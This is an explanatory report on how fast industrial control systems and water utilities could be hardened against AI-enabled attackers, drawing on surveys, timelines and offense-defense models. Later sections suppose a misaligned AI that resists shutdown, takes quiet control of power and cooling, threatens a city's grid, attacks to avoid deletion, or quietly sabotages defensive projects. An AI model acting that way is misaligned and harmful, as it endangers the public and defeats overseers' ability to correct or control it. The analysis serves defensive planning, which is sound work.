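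ICSPatch also doesn't change the firmware, which is where a manufacturer's security updates usually go. Rajput and colleagues describe two earlier tools, HERA and RapidPatch, that can patch the operating systems of small devices while they run. HERA needs debugging features that only certain chips have, and RapidPatch relies on patches from the operating system's developers.

Hotpatching doesn't seem to have become normal practice. In June 2026, Solsona Zea and colleagues still described plants that have to wait for a maintenance window to install patches. Manufacturers could help by building hotpatching into new controllers, but they would have to protect the feature well, since an attacker could also use it to change a running program.

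### Hardware, certificates, staff and money

When an owner replaces a controller, AI may help convert the old program but can't do the rewiring. If owners keep replacing so few controllers each year, faster conversion would hardly change how long old ones stay in service.

AI may make better protection affordable for equipment that stays in service. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) that there may be only 12 of a particular system in the world, too few for anyone to develop a security product for it. He argues that a company could use AI to tailor protections to those 12. If he is right, the owners of rare equipment would gain the most, though attackers can also use AI to study the same systems.

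Safety certification is slow partly because someone has to take responsibility for the result. AI could assemble the documents, but Wieczorek doesn't expect it to solve problems of trust and accountability. The NSA advises operators to keep a person involved in critical decisions. If AI leads manufacturers to release firmware more often, certifiers will have more versions to examine, and owners of certified equipment may have to skip more releases.

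A third of the organisations in SANS's 2026 survey use AI or other automation to make up for missing staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*. But 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. In another SANS survey, the two biggest limits on using AI for defence were a lack of AI skills and doubts about whether to trust it (Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a* (2026)). A utility with one control engineer may therefore have to train her to check the AI's work before it saves her any time.

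Budgets limit the use of even those tools that already work. In the main SANS survey, dedicated monitoring systems for control networks detected 38% of incidents, more than any other method, but 43% of respondents named budget as the main barrier to expanding them (Help Net Security, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, 2026).

AI can also create more hardening work. Some plants use it to run their processes, and Help Net Security reports that 26% of these systems can send data or commands back to the controls, mostly through a cloud connection. The owners of another 26% weren't sure whether theirs could. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends that the controls reject any value outside the equipment's limits and cap how fast a value can change. These checks would protect the equipment whether a faulty model or an intruder sent the command.

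### More flaws than plants can patch

Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, expects both faster patch releases and a "glut of unsupported software and firmware". He argues in POWER that manufacturers don't have enough developers to repair every version they ever sold, so many will secure current products and drop older ones. Companies like his supply this equipment and help decide how long to support it, which makes the warning more credible, but they also have a commercial reason to want customers to upgrade.

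Solsona Zea and colleagues likewise expect many critical firmware patches to arrive at once for devices that can't stop running. They say that some of the first companies with access to Mythos make industrial equipment, but don't name the companies.

Suppose a plant's engineers can install 40 updates at each of two outages a year, or 80 a year. They can keep up if vendors release 60 updates a year, but if AI raises that to 150, the backlog will be 70 updates after one year and 140 after two. Faster testing helps only if the engineers are limited to 40 updates per outage by testing rather than by the length of the outage.

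But the number of updates will probably grow more slowly than the number of flaws, because a new firmware version usually includes the earlier fixes. Ten flaws in one PLC may need only one update. Many flaws can also wait, as CISA found when it sorted those at a large federal agency. The plant above is in serious trouble only if it can't tell which of the 70 leftover updates are urgent, or if it has urgent flaws in products that no longer get updates.

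Attackers can also use AI to examine a patch for clues about the flaw it fixes, experts told Alspach. If a manufacturer uses AI to release a patch three months earlier, but the plant still has to wait for its outage to install it, attackers get those clues three months earlier. Manufacturers could help by publishing a firewall rule with every patch for owners to use until their next outage.

Owners of unsupported controllers have to rely on such barriers permanently. Solsona Zea and colleagues argue that plants must fit what used to be several years of hardening into a few quarters, but they also say that fixing the basics at a global company takes years. AI does little to resolve this conflict.

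### The OT Cybersecurity Coalition's proposals

On 17 November 2026, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition published 18 recommendations for Congress and the administration. It drew them from four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from industry, government and security companies. The coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* groups the recommendations by whether they aim to improve basic security, use AI to defend control systems, or keep services running during a disruption.

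The Coalition's proposals include stronger requirements for manufacturers to design secure products, protections for old equipment that owners can't patch, and more money for operators with few resources (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The Coalition also wants AI developers to work more closely with the government and infrastructure operators.

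The Coalition's members stand to gain from much of this. Its founders include Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Leaders Launch Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition* (2022). IEEE ComSoc's *U.S. cybersecurity firms seek tech standards to secure critical infrastructure* describes it as a lobbying group. If Congress funded AI-enabled defences, utilities would probably spend some of the money on these companies' products. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and funding for small operators addresses an obstacle that AI can't remove. But Congress could ask for evidence that a product closes attackers' routes into a plant before paying for it.

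John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that all the advice was good but that the industry had needed it 15 or 20 years ago. He said owners can't easily replace many old systems and can't even isolate some of them without causing serious trouble for the process. His objection applies most to the proposals on basic security, which still require outages and rewiring.

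It applies less to the proposals for keeping services running. Help Net Security reports that only 15% of the practitioners in SANS's survey said they could safely run critical processes by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know whether they could. A utility can find out by having its crews run one pumping station by hand for a weekend, which takes staff time but no new controller, certificate or AI model.

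## How quickly could infrastructure be hardened against a capable AI adversary?

If someone told each owner which devices were exposed, a sector could probably take most of them off the public internet in three to ten months. Dividing its control networks would take roughly four to nine years, and replacing its insecure controllers at least nine. A capable AI adversary is an AI system, misused by people or acting on its own, that can find and exploit weaknesses at least as well as an expert human team. Such systems may be freely available as early as 2027, which would leave time for little more than taking exposed devices off the public internet.

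### An estimate in four layers

The ranges below are judgements based on past cases.

| Work | One utility | Nine-tenths of a sector |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect exposed devices, change default passwords | 1 to 7 days | 3 to 10 months |
| Secure remote access, list equipment, start monitoring | 1 to 12 months | 1 to 6 years |
| Divide the control network | 1 to 3 years | 4 to 9 years |
| Replace insecure controllers | 5 to 20 years | 9 to 45 years |

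The estimate for exposed devices assumes that each owner is told that their device is exposed. If the number of exposed devices halves every month, as it did at first with the water-system screens in 2024, nine-tenths are no longer exposed after 3.3 months. If halving takes three months, this takes ten months. Without such notifications, the work may never finish, since the number of exposed devices has hardly changed since 2017.

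Remote access and monitoring need more staff time. The one-year figure is based on work as urgent as the year 2000 repair, and the six-year figure matches the last deadline for monitoring under the US power standards. In Christopher's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, the SANS survey, half of the incidents involved unauthorised access from outside. Only 13% of organisations had fully introduced advanced controls on remote access, such as recording each session. When asked about obstacles, 60% named a lack of money, time or staff, and 46% named old equipment that didn't work with the controls.

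The range for dividing networks comes mainly from the two deadlines for US nuclear plants, 3.8 and 8.8 years. A single plant with one outage a year might finish the work in one to three outages.

The nine-year figure for controllers assumes that they last ten years, that their ages are evenly spread and that every new one is secure. The 45-year figure assumes that owners replace 5% of the remaining old ones each year. A single utility could replace all its controllers in five years by replacing a fifth of them at each annual outage, if its vendor could supply them.

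Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, suggests faster patching first, then firewalls and segmentation, then security over the whole life of the equipment. But a utility with an exposed PLC should disconnect it before patching it.

### Which layers would finish in time?

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months. In the fast case, the best closed models are already capable enough, and attackers would have an open-weight equivalent in about six months. Open models may take longer to match the latest jump in capability, so three years is also plausible.

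Even if AI progresses slowly, ten years is a generous estimate of how long defenders have before they face a capable AI attacker. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, notes that the length of tasks AI systems can complete alone had been doubling about every seven months. If that continued, by the mid-2030s they could complete tasks alone that would take a person a whole career, which is much longer than an attacker needs to break into a utility.

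| Time available | Exposed devices | Remote access and monitoring | Divided networks | Controllers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Most, if owners get a list | Some utilities | Few | 2.5% |
| 3 years | Nearly all | Many utilities | Some plants | 15% |
| 10 years | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all | 50% |

The last column assumes a 20-year service life. The other columns assume that work starts now and that owners face continued pressure to finish it, which no federal rule currently provides for water utilities.

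AI progress could also be faster than in any of these cases. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a scenario that people worried about AI commonly discussed a decade or two ago, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. Operators could then unplug a few cables, but would otherwise have to rely on protections already in place.

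### Toner's adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the months between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability. Training the first such model is very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Permanently keeping the ability from criminals would therefore require controls that grew more intrusive and worked less well over time. Toner would use the buffer to prepare instead. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes reducing the harm from a given spread of AI abilities.

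For infrastructure, Toner suggests a large programme to teach operators about AI attacks and help them change their practices. She would also encourage companies to build the best models' abilities into defensive software before attackers get those abilities. She also suggests that governments plan for recovery after major attacks. She calls these suggestions a sketch by a non-expert.

If the buffer lasts four to seven months, it is long enough to secure the exposed devices but not much else. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, or that operators' practices may be too hard to overhaul. She supports temporarily delaying the release of open models and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so preparation can start sooner.

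With an extra year (18 months instead of six), a determined sector could secure most of its remote access, but at the normal rate it would replace only another 5% of its controllers. A delay therefore helps most if utilities use it to work on gateways, logins and monitoring. Toner's argument covers people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI that tries to take control.

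### Do better tools on both sides favour the defender?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws. Suppose a product has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The expected number that only the attacker knows is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

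If a programmable logic controller (PLC) has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find two independently and at random, the attacker can expect to find 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 that the defender has missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, but falls to 0.9 if each finds nine. Better tools on both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, once the defender misses few flaws. The defender also gains if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, which seems plausible for similar AI models.

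In the model, a flaw is closed once the defender finds it, but in a control system someone still has to install the fix. If owners have installed a share p of the available fixes, the number of flaws open to the attacker becomes min(N, A) × (1 − p × min(N, D)/N).

| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Open to the attacker, all fixes installed | Open to the attacker, half installed |
|---|---|---|
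| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In this version, if owners install half of the fixes or fewer, better tools on both sides never reduce the number of flaws open to the attacker. This probably applies to many control systems, since so many run firmware that is years out of date. Exposed devices are more promising, because owners can often close an open connection the same day they learn of it.

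*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions the value of asking which side the balance favours, since the aim is to push it towards defence either way. A government could, for example, push owners to install a larger share of security fixes.

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects defence to win in the end. He argues that once good bug-finding AI is widely available, developers will use it to remove bugs before they release software. He concedes that an attacker who gets such a tool first would find many bugs in the short term. He also thinks hardware will need much stricter checking.

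His argument is persuasive for software not yet written, but less so for controllers already in service. Small utilities may also be slow to benefit. *The Dual Use Gap* argues that attackers can repeat an attack across many weak targets, while a defence has to work in each network. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that many organisations have enough custom-built equipment that they need to invest in defence themselves, even when a large supplier protects its part well.

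### Buterin and the authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers and users did not intend, kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario lets the leading AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install protective equipment in buildings.

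The same reasoning applies to controllers. Robots that could build a factory could presumably rewire a control cabinet, so replacing old PLCs would no longer take decades. The robots would still need new hardware, and the plant would still have to shut down while they installed it.

Buterin wants to protect potential targets instead of relying on one dominant power to find and stop every threat. He thinks this can work only if many parties control physical security, the leading AI can't hack everyone's defences at once, and it can't persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. Infrastructure that uses the same default password in twenty towns doesn't meet the second condition.

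Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that more time would allow more defence, but fears that a friendly AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would also need a well-aligned AI, which he considers unlikely. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month lag seems fine, because it would take years to build physical infrastructure and years to take over.

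Davidson's point is strong against an AI that has to build factories before it can win, but weaker for a water utility, because an intruder can stop a pump without new equipment. A shortage of robots would slow the AI's expansion, but it would also slow work on replacing the PLC that runs the pump.

### Could operators move much faster under pressure?

Most operators in the record had little reason to hurry. Managers saw few attacks, regulators gave them years to comply, and customers didn't ask about PLCs. The estimate may therefore reflect operators' priorities more than how fast the work could physically be done.

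Some arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose a utility has 500 insecure controllers and replacing one takes a crew three working days. Five crews would finish in 300 working days, or about 14 months. Labour alone doesn't explain why a fleet takes decades to turn over. The owner also has to get the parts, convert the programs and stop the process. During a national emergency, every other utility would want the same engineers.

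With enough money and the urgency of the Y2K repairs in 1999, a sector might divide its networks in two to four years and replace most of its insecure controllers in five to ten. These figures are more speculative than those in the table, because no country has tried such an effort.

Pressure doesn't always speed up hardening, as outdated control software in wartime Ukraine showed. A utility with two operators can't hurry work that nobody there knows how to do. Pressure also tends to come late. Christopher found that organisations which had an incident in 2025 invested heavily in response tools afterwards.

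### Would the same barriers stop a stronger attacker?

Few past attackers had the skill of Stuxnet's developers, so a barrier that has kept a utility safe for ten years may never have been tested by an expert. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* warns that AI can turn this rare expertise into something average criminals can buy.

An intruder's speed also affects how many barriers a utility needs. Suppose an intruder needs ten hours to get past each barrier, and defenders notice an intruder once every five hours on average. The chance of passing one barrier unnoticed is e^(−2), or 13.5%, and the chance of passing three is 0.25%. If AI cuts the time per barrier to five hours, the chance of passing all three unnoticed rises to 5%, twenty times as high. The utility would need six barriers to bring it back to 0.25%.

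*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that when defenders lose speed relative to attackers, the number of barriers has to grow in proportion. Defenders can also slow attacks down, for instance by requiring a person's approval for risky actions or locking an account after failed logins. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

Existing barriers seem to help against today's intruders. According to SANS, the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" in well-structured industrial networks. But a stronger attacker may also weaken the defence itself. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI arms race in which offensive AI makes attacks more effective and, separately, reduces the value of the defensive AI the other side has bought.

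The safest measures are therefore those that depend least on the attacker's skill. An attacker can't reach a pump through a modem that has been removed, or send it a command through a one-way gateway. A relay wired directly to a pump can stop it from overheating whatever the PLC commands. A patched VPN, a strong password and an alarm all help, but a better attacker may find a new flaw, steal the login or avoid the alarm, so a sector could finish the second layer on time and still be vulnerable.

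### A misaligned AI that still needs power stations

An AI runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and eventually replacement. Until robots can provide all three, people have to run the power stations and factories. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep operating would therefore have a reason not to break them. In *AI 2027*, the AI attacks humanity only after it has built its own factories and solar panels across the land.

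An AI's dependence on infrastructure protects only the parts it needs. The AI could cut off one region's water while sparing the grid that feeds its data centres. It might also gain more from quiet access than from damage. Control over the systems that power and cool a data centre could help it resist a shutdown, and access to a city's grid would let it make a credible threat. It could also learn how operators respond to faults. Human hacking groups such as VOLTZITE already use quiet access in somewhat similar ways.

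Whether waiting helps the AI depends on which side gains faster. The AI gains as companies build more robots and hand more decisions to software, while defenders gain as they close routes of attack and look for intruders. If defenders have a 1% chance of finding the AI's hidden access each month, the chance that they find it within two years is 21%. At 5% a month, it is 71%. Better monitoring makes waiting riskier for the AI, which is a good reason to start monitoring control networks well before replacing the controllers.

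An AI that expects its developers to replace it may attack while it still depends on infrastructure that people run. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that such an AI might prefer a small chance of success to certain deletion. It might also misjudge its chances, or have a narrow goal that doesn't require taking over anything. An agent like those that broke into Hugging Face might never consider who keeps its power on, so utilities shouldn't assume that an AI's need for electricity will protect them.

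### What if AI tools do the hardening?

Abram Demski, who also replied to Buterin's essay, points out that AI would develop the new defensive technologies in the scenario. If the best AIs were misaligned and working together, they could fail to produce the technologies that mattered, or produce poor versions. Kokotajlo adds that a misaligned AI could support many impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. People might disagree for years about whether the neglect was deliberate.

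Davidson suggests that the company check for sabotage by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the experts propose an excellent idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence of sabotage, and the company can train the model against it. Davidson doubts that a company would make this much effort.

Some of the work is easier to check. An outsider can scan a utility's addresses to see whether a PLC is still exposed, and a control engineer can read a short firewall rule or try a new program on a spare controller. New firmware is much harder to check, because a deliberate flaw may look like an ordinary mistake. A review by a second company's model would help, but Demski notes that companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, so both models could miss the same flaw.

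An AI tool that could change the firewalls of a thousand utilities would be an excellent target for attackers, even if the AI itself were harmless. A utility can instead give the AI only a copy of its firewall rules and have an engineer enter its proposed changes. This takes longer, but the slowest steps of hardening involve physical work anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defence may speed up attacks, since the same abilities are useful for both.

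### How long can people run the process by hand?

A utility that can run its pumps by hand can keep water flowing even after an attacker has defeated every other protection. Among SANS respondents, 15% could operate manually for more than 48 hours. In an earlier SANS result, 56% of organisations had a documented plan for reduced or manual operation and had practised it. The two figures are compatible because the 56% would include a utility whose plan keeps only half its pumps running for a day.

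More than half of the incidents in Christopher's survey took at least two days to clean up after containment, and 19% took over a month. Some of these incidents never stopped the automatic controls, so the share that required long manual operation was probably smaller. Only about a third of organisations test how they would recover their control systems, although 66% have backups or similar arrangements.

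Staffing limits how many pumping stations a utility can run by hand. Keeping one person at a station around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time workers, so ten stations would take 42. Storage greatly reduces the number needed, because a worker who fills a tank that lasts ten hours can leave and run another pump. Utilities can also borrow crews from their neighbours, unless the same attack has hit them too.

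Manual operation also needs suitable equipment. A worker can't start a pump by hand if its only switch sends a request to the infected PLC. Some chemical processes change too quickly for people to control safely, so the best plan may be to shut them down safely. Processes that can run manually have to stay in manual until someone has cleaned or replaced the controllers, which could take weeks if hundreds of utilities need the same part.

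For many water utilities, though, this is one of the few protections that works against a very capable attacker and takes only months to build. The OT Cyber Coalition wants US policy on AI security to make continuity of service a central aim.
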